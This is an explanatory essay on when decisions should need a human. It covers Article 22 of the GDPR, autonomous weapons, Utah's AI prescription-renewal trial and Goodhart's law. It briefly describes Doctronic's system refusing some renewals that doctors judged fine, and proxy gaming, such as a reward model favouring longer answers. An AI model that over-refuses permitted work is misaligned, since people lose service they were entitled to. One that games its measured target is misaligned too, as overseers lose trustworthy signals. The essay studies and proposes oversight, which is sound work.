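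The remaining argument is that some decisions express respect, care or blame, which a machine can't express. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which the usual case for replacing flawed humans leaves out. Punishment is the clearest example. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment condemns the offender as well as hurting him, and it is hard to see how a sentence could condemn anyone if no person endorsed it. The argument applies to verdicts and sentences but not to bail hearings, which come before any conviction, when a judge shouldn't be condemning the defendant. Even for sentences, it doesn't settle how much the judge must decide, since a judge could still condemn the offender while choosing a sentence within a maximum that an algorithm had set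 for the case.

Public opinion gives these arguments some support. Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* mentions research in which people saw human judges as fairer than AI ones. This perception may only reflect what people are used to.

### Huq's reply

Huq examined the possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and rejected all of them. He argued that people choose the data and aim of nearly every algorithm, so some human involvement is almost guaranteed. The right therefore adds something only if it requires a person to exercise judgment after the machine has classified someone.

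He doubts that defendants have a strong interest in taking part for its own sake. In American criminal trials, he notes, they usually take part through a lawyer, so the law seems to protect the choice of a representative more than personal involvement. This doesn't quite answer Susienka, whose concern is with the listener. A defendant who speaks through a lawyer is still heard by a human.

Huq's argument about statistical evidence is more damaging. He borrows the philosopher Martin Smith's example of a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out of the room, can reasonably guess that it is blue. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because she would have believed something else if the screen had been another colour. Huq accepts that this difference matters for deterrence, since staying innocent would do little to protect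 people from punishment if courts relied on statistics alone. But he says that deterrence is the state's interest, and that most official uses of machine learning predict what people will do instead of establishing what they did. On this view, the defendant in the hard case can't object to a bail prediction just because it is based on other people's records.

Huq finds appeals to dignity unpersuasive unless they define the word. He cites a survey that found five meanings in the US Supreme Court's opinions alone. Susienka offers a theory of dignity, though she oddly lists Huq among the supporters of a right to a human decision. Huq adds that dignity can be a reason to use machines. Users of Woebot, an automated therapist, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and people claiming welfare might feel the same about software.

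He takes the wider effects on society more seriously. Automation makes official power easier to use, so requiring a person could limit its use. With armed drones, he says there might be an obligation to keep people involved if doing so led to fewer strikes without seriously harming the war effort. But he doubts that individuals separately exercising a personal right could do much to restrain a powerful state or company.

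Huq's alternative is a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The system would have to avoid flawed data, meet the industry's usual performance standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reads this as a right to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. In the hard case, the defendant could apparently use this right to demand the algorithm's answer instead of the judge's.

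Yet Huq also says that machines should not make ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments, and that many questions in civil and criminal trials involve such judgments. This puts him close to the limited form of the view he criticises. The main difference is that he bases the limit on what the technology can do, so better technology could move it, whereas Susienka's limit would not change however good the predictions became.

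### Petrov and the false alarm

The classic example in favour of human judgment is from the Cold War. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when its satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. His job was to warn his superiors of an attack. He told them it was a false alarm, although he had no proof. The system was new and he didn't trust it, and he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

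Petrov's decision shows that a person can use knowledge a system lacks to catch a failure its designers didn't foresee. He knew something about how a nuclear war would probably start, while the satellites could only detect bright spots.

The Soviet warning system that Petrov doubted was unreliable, so his case isn't evidence about superhuman systems. But even a much better detector would have required something like his scepticism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any night is 1 in 100,000, that the satellites would detect every attack, and that they give a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. Over 100,000 nights, they would give about 100 false alarms and one true one, so a single alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being real. Software could also do this calculation, if somebody had included the chance of an attack.

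One case also can't tell us how often people get such decisions right. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that anyone else on duty would have raised the alarm. If he was right, the safeguard that night was Petrov, and a rule requiring a human would not have been enough. Nor does anyone know what the Soviet leaders would have done with a warning. Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet commanders had ordered a fighter pilot to shoot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Humans made that decision from start to finish. (How often human reviewers catch a machine's errors is a question for larger studies.)

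A better argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear launch holds even if they are no more accurate than machines. If a launch requires both an alarm and a person's agreement, it will happen less often than if an alarm is enough. A country may then sometimes fail to answer a real attack, but that risk seems worth accepting when a mistaken launch could kill millions and can't be undone.

### The right in law

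As early as 1978, a French law barred judges from basing a decision about someone's conduct on automated profiling. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This looks like the broad form of the view, but it has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

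The word "solely" matters even more because, under official guidance that Huq cites, a meaningful human review takes a decision outside Article 22. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability*, nobody has explained how to judge the quality of such a review. A company might therefore hope to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

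The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023 with its SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor credit score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself a decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise neither company would have been answerable under Article 22, since SCHUFA would only have calculated a score and the lender would have had a person involved. The ruling doesn't ensure that anyone considers the applicant carefully. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right has failed at everything people wanted from it, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law should find other ways to foster human agency.

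Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and the courts, so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, but they don't generally have to approve each case. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it (with some exemptions for police and border control). These requirements don't apply yet. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to August 2028.

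American law has no general equivalent of Article 22. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing, but not as the deciding factor in whether an offender could safely be supervised in the community. Huq thinks the constitutional right to a jury would probably prevent a machine from deciding guilt. In California, a 2026 measure bars employers from relying on AI alone to fire someone, after the governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2025. Like the asymmetric rule for bail, the measure requires a person to be involved in the harmful decision.

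### Autonomous and nuclear weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that whoever activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. This is again the limited form of the view, and it could still allow a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles.

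The two bans have different justifications. Better engineering might make a weapon predictable, but it wouldn't answer the objection to machines choosing which people to kill. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2019 that even someone who believed such weapons would one day kill fewer civilians than soldiers do might recoil from leaving the decision to an algorithm. Part of its reason was that victims would have nobody to hold to account, which is a separate problem. Setting that problem aside, anyone who still objected would have to justify the extra civilian deaths caused by using soldiers instead, and I know of no settled answer to how many the objection could justify.

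Governments have discussed how to regulate autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave experts two years to draft an instrument but left open whether it would be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before the conference. But the Geneva forum works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

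The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require anyone to approve each strike. Even when someone does, they may have little time to think. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* notes that AI can cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours to minutes or seconds.

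In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was negotiating a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected any limits set by a private contractor, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

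The courts have since split. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the label in March and later ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label issued under a different rule, as Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. That ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

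Neither court had to decide whether a machine may choose whom to kill, and Anthropic's stated objection doesn't settle that question either. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports the company's view that today's models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely, an objection that would no longer apply if the models became reliable. The Pentagon's complaint was about who sets the limits, and a person could agree with it and still want Congress to ban weapons that make these decisions.

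Governments have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons, at least in public statements. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The statement isn't a treaty and has no means of verification. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the judging of warnings, which was Petrov's job. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 had already gone further, committing the US to keep a person in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as to carrying it out. Under the 2024 wording alone, a launch decision would still count as human if a president made it within minutes, relying entirely on a computer's false alarm.

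## The case for controlling the system instead of each decision

A president with minutes to act on a computer's warning approves the launch but has little control over what led to it. People who hold the third position think human approval often gives people this little control. They would rather have people concentrate their effort before a system starts work and after its results come in, when there is time to think, and let the system decide the cases in between.

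This takes more staff than it might seem. Gaube and colleagues point out that an organisation has to assign oversight to particular people and train them for it.

### Five steps in Utah's prescription trial

Readers can see all five steps of system-level control (aim, limits, tests, monitoring and stopping) in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, because the state has published its contract with the company, Doctronic.

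Many patients take the same drug for years and need a doctor to renew the prescription now and then, often without an appointment. Utah agreed to let Doctronic's system renew these prescriptions. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

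Doctronic's system handles prescription refills, with the aim of keeping patients supplied with drugs they already take and saving doctors' time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, includes how often doctors agree with the system as one of its main measures. That is sensible for a first trial, but agreement alone could never show that the system was better than doctors. If it spotted a dangerous combination of drugs that the reviewing doctor had missed, that would count as a disagreement. The American College of Physicians is also concerned because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Doctronic's system does ask about symptoms and side effects, but it could match doctors on nearly every refill and still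 be worse at noticing the occasional patient who needs an appointment.

The system's limits are fairly tight. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. It can renew only drugs on a fixed list of about 190, which excludes controlled substances. The list includes vitamin E and melatonin, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, so some mistakes could be serious. The system has to check the patient's identity, a photo of the label or bottle, and the latest prescription records. Cases outside the guidelines go to a doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point.

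Testing has three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, which is case-level control. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals to the pharmacy by itself and doctors review all of them afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic sends the state monthly reports on approvals, refusals, doctors' agreement and complaints, and must also report any harm it learns of. Either side can stop the trial at any time, for any reason.

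The agreement's weak point is that it doesn't tie stopping the trial to test results. It lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no score that the system must reach, and the trial moves to its next phase after a certain number of patients, regardless of how those patients fared. Officials could still end the trial if the results were bad, but they would be deciding what counts as bad after seeing the results, when the service is already running and the company wants to continue.

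### What Utah has found so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the system recommended 72 for renewal. The reviewing doctor agreed with about 66 of those and wanted more information on about 6. After a second doctor's review, only about 2 still had neither doctor's endorsement. Doctors thought the system had been too cautious in about 9 of the 28 requests it didn't approve.

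Those are good results for a cautious assistant, but the sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. The state has started an independent evaluation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months in, says officials knew of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits either. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit deliberately.

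None of this is evidence about delegation yet, because seven months in, the trial was still in its first phase, with a doctor approving every renewal. Sources also disagree about how closely the system will be checked, so a patient would struggle to find out. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, while the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports an initial review of 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be much more cautious than 250 patients in all. The state may have changed the terms, or the reports may be wrong.

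Utah did not consult its licensing board before the trial. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter of protest, and officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board wanted the trial suspended, but the state continued it and set up a working group with the board.

Later trials have better controls. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes one by Nolla Health, whose system has been prescribing first-time acne treatments since October, choosing from eight creams, gels and similar products. A physician reviews prescriptions beforehand for the first 100 patients and weekly afterwards for the next 400, then spot-checks at least 10% a month. The licensing board chose the physician who oversees the reviews. Two other companies, one of which renews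 prescriptions as Doctronic does, need regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight. This requirement closes much of the gap in Doctronic's schedule, because someone has to look at the results and decide they are good enough.

### Eye screening, cars and AI agents

The FDA has approved a system that makes a small medical decision on its own. IDx-DR, authorised in 2018, checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and no eye specialist has to read them. The system either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another screening in a year.

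Its makers had to show beforehand that it worked in the kind of clinic where people would use it. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They had set pass marks of 85% for detecting the disease and 82.5% for correctly clearing people without it, and the system scored 87.2% and 90.7%. It missed about one in eight people who had the disease. A careful specialist might miss fewer, but many people with diabetes don't see a specialist every year, and for them the alternative may be no screening. Repeating the test each year also gives the system another chance to catch what it missed.

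California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues driverless-car permits in stages, with separate ones for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. It can suspend any of them. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, about three weeks after an accident in San Francisco. A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The suspension stopped Cruise from running cars without a driver in the state, but it came too late to help the pedestrian. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on the robotaxi business the following year.

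Singapore's January 2026 framework covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves. According to the Norwegian technology site Digi.no, people approve an agent's work only at critical or irreversible points. Technical limits restrict what the agent can do in between, and other agents monitor it and report misbehaviour. For example, an agent might compare suppliers and fill in the forms by itself but need a person's approval before sending the money. People therefore control a few steps case by case and the rest through limits and monitoring built into the system. But the framework is voluntary guidance, so it has no equivalent of a revocable permit or a trial with published results.

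### Six conditions for delegation

A staged permit can make delegation safer, but a government still has to judge which decisions are suitable for delegation. Someone who holds the third position would set six conditions, which the table applies to four cases.

| Condition | Insulin dosing | Ground-collision avoidance in fighters | Pretrial release | Tax policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aim can be measured well enough | Yes, as blood glucose | Yes, the aircraft misses the ground | Partly: courts can count arrests, but the harm of jail is hard to price | No, people disagree about the aim |
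| Feedback is frequent | Every few minutes | Rare in service, but test pilots can create it | Months later, and only for people released | Years later, mixed with everything else in the economy |
| Errors can be reversed or compensated | Usually, if someone notices in time | A needless climb can, a crash can't | Money can compensate for jail but can't give back the time | Partly, through refunds |
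| Performance was shown in the conditions of use | Yes, in patients' daily lives | Yes, in test flights and service | For full delegation, only in simulations | No |
| Affected people can contest or opt out | Yes | The pilot can override it | They can contest but not opt out | Mostly by voting |
| A working fallback remains | Manual dosing | The pilot, if conscious | Judges, if they keep hearing cases | The legislature |

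Insulin dosing comes closest to meeting all six. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes and software adjusts the pump, although the wearer usually still has to enter meals. In a six-month trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes, published by Sue Brown and colleagues in 2019, users of one such system increased their time in the target range from 61% to 71%, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. Nobody could approve nearly 300 adjustments a day, especially while asleep. It also helps that the wearer, who bears the risk, can turn the system off.

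The F-16's ground-collision system compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain and, at the last moment before a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force began installing it in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Some of them had passed out from the force of a turn, so they couldn't approve the manoeuvre or take over. On a strict reading, the system does poorly on feedback, reversibility and fallback, but it is still an easy case for delegation because the alternative is a crash. Engineers also made up for the lack of everyday feedback by having test pilots fly at the ground on purpose. The conditions therefore have to include a comparison with what would happen if the system did nothing, and can't work as a checklist on which every item has to pass.

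Pretrial release appears to fail in the table, but releasing a defendant differs a lot from jailing one. If software could only release people, the court would learn how each of the software's decisions turned out, since everyone released would be free to offend or not. If it could also jail people, the court wouldn't learn whether those it jailed would have offended, as happened in the bail study. A released defendant also has nothing to contest, and a prosecutor who objects could ask a judge for a hearing. So the conditions favour the same asymmetric rule as the arguments about dignity did, but for mostly practical reasons. The rule's main drawback remains that a released defendant may hurt someone, and the court can rearrest him but can't undo the injury.

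Tax policy fails the first condition, and better technology won't help much. In 2020 Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce trained an AI system to set income taxes in a small simulated economy, where software agents gathered materials and built houses. The system was trained to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. Somebody had to choose that formula, and a voter who cares twice as much about equality would want a different one. Software could still do tasks whose answers people can check, such as forecasting what each proposed tax would raise or working out an individual's bill under a tax that a legislature had chosen.

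### How legislatures control expert agencies

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to bodies that know more than they do. The US Congress can't set every limit on air pollution, so it creates agencies of specialists and gives them power to make rules. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks at how American administrative law keeps such agencies under control. Caputo is writing about using AI to govern AI, for example to work out when a company should test a model for dangerous abilities. But the problem is much the same in bail or medicine, where the overseer also knows less than the agent and the agent's aims may drift from the ones it was given.

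Congress can delegate power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and on questions of major importance it has to delegate explicitly. Caputo suggests that some choices about AI, such as the thresholds for critical risks and the military use of autonomous AI, might similarly be reserved for people, or at least need substantial human direction. For bail, the equivalent would be a statute that named the offences to predict and set the threshold for jail.

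Agencies must also explain themselves. A court may not know enough chemistry to say whether a pollution limit is right, but it can check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than plausible ones it made up later. Before making a rule, an agency usually has to publish a proposal and respond to comments. Caputo thinks this makes decisions better as well as more legitimate, since the people affected often know things the experts don't. For instance, a bail court that consulted former defendants might learn that many missed hearings because they couldn't get a lift.

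The comparison between AI systems and agencies is weakest when it comes to giving reasons. A language model can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, which the law forbids agencies to do. Caputo thinks researchers might eventually be able to inspect a model's internal workings, or the reasoning it writes out before answering, and get a better guarantee that the stated reasons are the real ones than anyone gets from a human agency. For now that is only a hope, but some narrow systems don't need it. If a risk score is the sum of five weighted facts, anyone who can see the sum can see the true reasons for the score.

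Controlling the system also means deciding how much freedom to allow it. For forty years American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, which Caputo reads as a judgment that agencies had too much autonomy and too little oversight. Lawyers still disagree about this after decades of practice with human agencies, so the right amount of freedom for an AI system is unlikely to be obvious. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law doesn't fit many of the problems.

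### Finding errors late

One objection to monitoring aggregate results is that somebody has to be harmed before anyone notices, and the warning can come late. If doctors check a random 5% of renewals, as Doctronic's final phase allows, each bad renewal has a 1 in 20 chance of being checked. On average, the system will have made 20 bad renewals by the time a doctor looks at one, or 10 if doctors check 10%. These averages don't depend on how rare the errors are. At two bad renewals a month, a 5% sample would take about ten months to include one, and the doctor would still have to recognise the error.

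Complaints should shorten the delay in finding errors. Pharmacists in Utah can see that an AI system approved a renewal and can send it to a doctor, and patients can complain to the state. Doctors could also check blood thinners more often than vitamins. But these measures don't catch harm that neither the patient nor the pharmacist can see, such as a drug slowly damaging someone's kidneys. Defenders of system-level control can fairly answer that a doctor approving every refill misses things too, though how many is a separate question. That answer depends on the errors being mild or correctable. When a single error is grave and permanent, finding out ten months later isn't good enough unless the alternative is worse, as it is for the unconscious pilot.

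### When the vendor holds the controls

The phrase "people control the system" also leaves unclear which people are in control. In Utah, Doctronic wrote the safety plan, employs the reviewing doctors, runs the monitoring software and compiles the monthly reports. The state can end the trial, but it relies mostly on information from Doctronic. California also relied on information from the company when it regulated Cruise. The Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had at first shown it video only up to the car's initial stop, before the dragging, although Cruise disputed this. An agency that Congress creates may drift from its purpose, but unlike a company such as Doctronic, it doesn't sell the decisions it makes.

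Responding to early results, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found some refusals too cautious. That may well be right, but approving more requests will normally mean approving more that should have gone to a doctor. How many of those to accept for each patient spared a delay is a value judgment. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the company charges $4 per renewal, so it has a financial reason to approve more. The agreement requires the state's written approval for changes to the safety plan, but the plan itself provides for regular updates to "safety parameters", so it is unclear whether Doctronic would need approval for this change.

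Utah has some protection against this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can't approve a trial alone, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, because the head of the agency that regulates the profession has to sign too. The independent evaluation and Nolla's board-chosen physician go further, since they let someone the company didn't pick see the cases. A regulator could go further still by setting the acceptable rate of wrong approvals itself and requiring the company to ask before changing any setting that affects that rate.

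## Does a better score on the target mean a better decision?

Whoever controls an AI system has to give it a target that can be measured. People want a prescription service to keep patients well, but what they can count each month is renewals and complaints. These are proxies, measurable quantities that engineers build a system to optimise in place of what people want. Most of the evidence for delegation consists of scores on proxies, such as arrests as a proxy for crime, or professors' ratings as a proxy for how good a psychologist a student became.

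In most consequential decisions, the target a system is scored on differs from the aim, so the system can improve its score while making worse decisions. Chess is an exception because the target, winning, is also the aim.

### Ten units of effort

Suppose a prescription service has 10 units of effort to divide between renewing prescriptions promptly, which it counts, and noticing when a patient is getting worse, which it doesn't. If it spends *a* units on renewals and *b* units on noticing, the true value of the service is √*a* + √*b*. Each extra unit spent on either task therefore adds less than the one before. The first unit spent on noticing adds 1.00, and the fifth adds 0.24.

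Human staff waste 2 of their 10 units and split the other 8 equally, for a true value of 4.0. A system that wastes nothing but measures only *a* puts all 10 units into *a*. The measured part rises from 2.0 to 3.16, while the true value falls from 4.0 to 3.16.

| Who decides | Effort on *a* | Effort on *b* | Measured part, √*a* | True value, √*a* + √*b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff (2 units wasted) | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
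| Best possible split | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| System that must give *b* at least 4 | 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| System partway to its target | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| System nearly at its target | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| System that sees only *a* | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Neglecting *b* a little does no harm compared with the wasteful staff. The damage comes late. The last unit the system moves adds 0.16 to renewals but takes away 1.00 of noticing. A manager who reads only the measured column sees steady improvement down the whole table.

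Requiring *b* to be at least 4 gives 4.45, which is better than either the staff or the unrestricted system and almost as good as the best possible split. But somebody has to check *b*. The service may have no count of missed illnesses, but it could require the system to spend 4 units asking about symptoms. This helps only to the extent that asking leads the system to notice illnesses, and a system could ask every question without using the answers.

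If the staff wasted more than half of their effort and split the rest evenly, their true value would drop below 3.16, and the system that pursues only the target would beat them. An incomplete target can therefore lose less value than wasted human effort does.

### A theorem about what the target leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a much more general result. In their model, a person values *L* features of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited, so the features can't all keep increasing forever. The person gives a robot a target that includes only some of the features, and the robot raises its score on that target as far as it can.

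If two conditions hold, the robot will eventually push overall value for the person below any given level, however low, whichever features the target includes. The first is that trade-offs eventually turn bad, so changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the states that are both feasible and worth at least *u* form a compact set, for every *u*.) Diminishing returns and rising costs can both produce this. The second condition is that at least one feature missing from the target can fall far enough.

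Taking resources from a feature that the target leaves out frees them for one that it includes, so taking more always raises the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the target. As the system optimises this target, overall value rises, levels off and then drops quickly. The same happens whichever two features they choose.

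The size of the loss depends heavily on the second condition. In the prescription service, effort on noticing can't go below zero, so the true value never falls below 3.16. The theorem also assumes that the robot pursues one fixed target indefinitely, but most organisations eventually change their targets. And a system that can only approve or refuse a refill can change much less of the world than the robot in the model.

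One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to make the robot leave every unmentioned feature as it was. Any gain on a suitable target is then a real gain. The floor under *b* is a looser version of the same idea. They admit that the remedy is hard to apply, since the robot has to avoid disturbing a large set of things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to revise the target regularly. At each review, people aim the robot at whatever they currently care about most relative to the resources it takes. If an overseer of the prescription service saw 6 units going to renewals and 4 to noticing, she would switch the target to noticing, and repeated small switches would keep the split close to 5 and 5. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

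This is a mathematical argument for the monitoring that system-level control relies on, but it needs further assumptions. One is that the robot doesn't destroy resources for a trivial gain, because otherwise the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Another is that it doesn't change the world too much between reviews. For example, a committee that meets twice a year can't steer a system that reorders a waiting list overnight. The overseer also has to see *b* at least roughly, or she won't know when to switch.

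### Four ways a proxy fails

This family of problems is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms.

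In the regressional form, anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better players than average, but their skill will be less exceptional than their height. A team can correct for this by expecting less of them.

The extremal form appears when selection goes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal were related. Height helps most basketball players, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. The prescription service fails in this way too, because effort on renewals helps up to a point and then does harm. (Unfamiliar conditions can break a proxy without any such selection.)

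In the causal form of Goodhart's law, a measure and a goal are correlated only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a possible example involving a model that scores a chatbot's answers. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the scoring model may learn to reward length. Selecting answers with high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

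The adversarial form requires someone whose aims differ from those of whoever sets the target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells the story of colonial Hanoi, where officials paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed and supply more. Expecting less of the highest scorers helps the basketball team, but it would not have stopped the rat catchers from doing this.

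### When over-optimisation does little harm

Sometimes people can optimize a proxy very hard and still get more of what they want. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, wrote the score as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is the error. They asked what happens to *G* among the cases with the very highest scores.

A case can score highly because it is good or because error raises its score. Which matters more depends largely on the tails of the distributions of quality and error, meaning how often each takes extreme values. Height has light tails, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, whereas a few people are many thousands of times richer than average because wealth has heavy tails.

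*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on the goal. It finds that if the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, choosing ever higher scores keeps improving the goal. For example, if the goal has a variance of 4 and the error is independent with a variance of 1, about four-fifths of the top scorers' lead over the average comes from the goal, however high the cutoff.

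The score stops being useful for ranking the very best, because the correlation between *M* and *G* shrinks towards zero at the top. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. A hospital that hired surgeons by such a score would get excellent surgeons but have little idea which of them was best.

If the error has a heavy tail and the goal doesn't, the highest scores come mostly from large errors. If the error is also independent of the goal, selecting harder for high scores stops helping. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the largest errors tended to occur where the goal was lowest, so selecting harder drove the goal towards its minimum. The goal fell faster there when the error's tail was somewhat lighter, so the thickness of the tail doesn't by itself determine how much harm to expect. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to general-purpose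 AI and also describes the case where the goal has the heavier tail and optimisation remains useful.

This is fairly reassuring for many narrow systems. A bail score is a probability, so it can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points, whereas a target such as profit has no obvious ceiling. But people seldom know how a real proxy's errors are distributed, since measuring them would require measuring the goal itself. Majka and El-Mhamdi's list of future work includes studying the tails of real error distributions and finding ways to combine several proxies so that their errors partly cancel.

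The theory also concerns extreme scores, but even without them, a modest error can do a lot of harm if it always falls on the same people.

### Medical bills as a measure of illness

American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so many programmes use software to choose patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that the software often uses a patient's predicted medical spending as a measure of need. Sicker patients cost more on average, but white patients have had better access to care than equally sick Black patients, so their care costs more.

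Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed the effect of this in 2019 by comparing a widely used algorithm's risk scores with patients' medical records at one large academic hospital. The algorithm automatically flagged patients in the top 3% of risk scores for the extra-care programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Among people with the same number of conditions, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients' care.

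The algorithm was designed to predict costs, and it did so equally well for Black and white patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out. But even perfect cost predictions would have ranked a Black patient below an equally sick white patient with higher future costs. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, the model would have passed a conventional validity test because cost is reliable and well measured.

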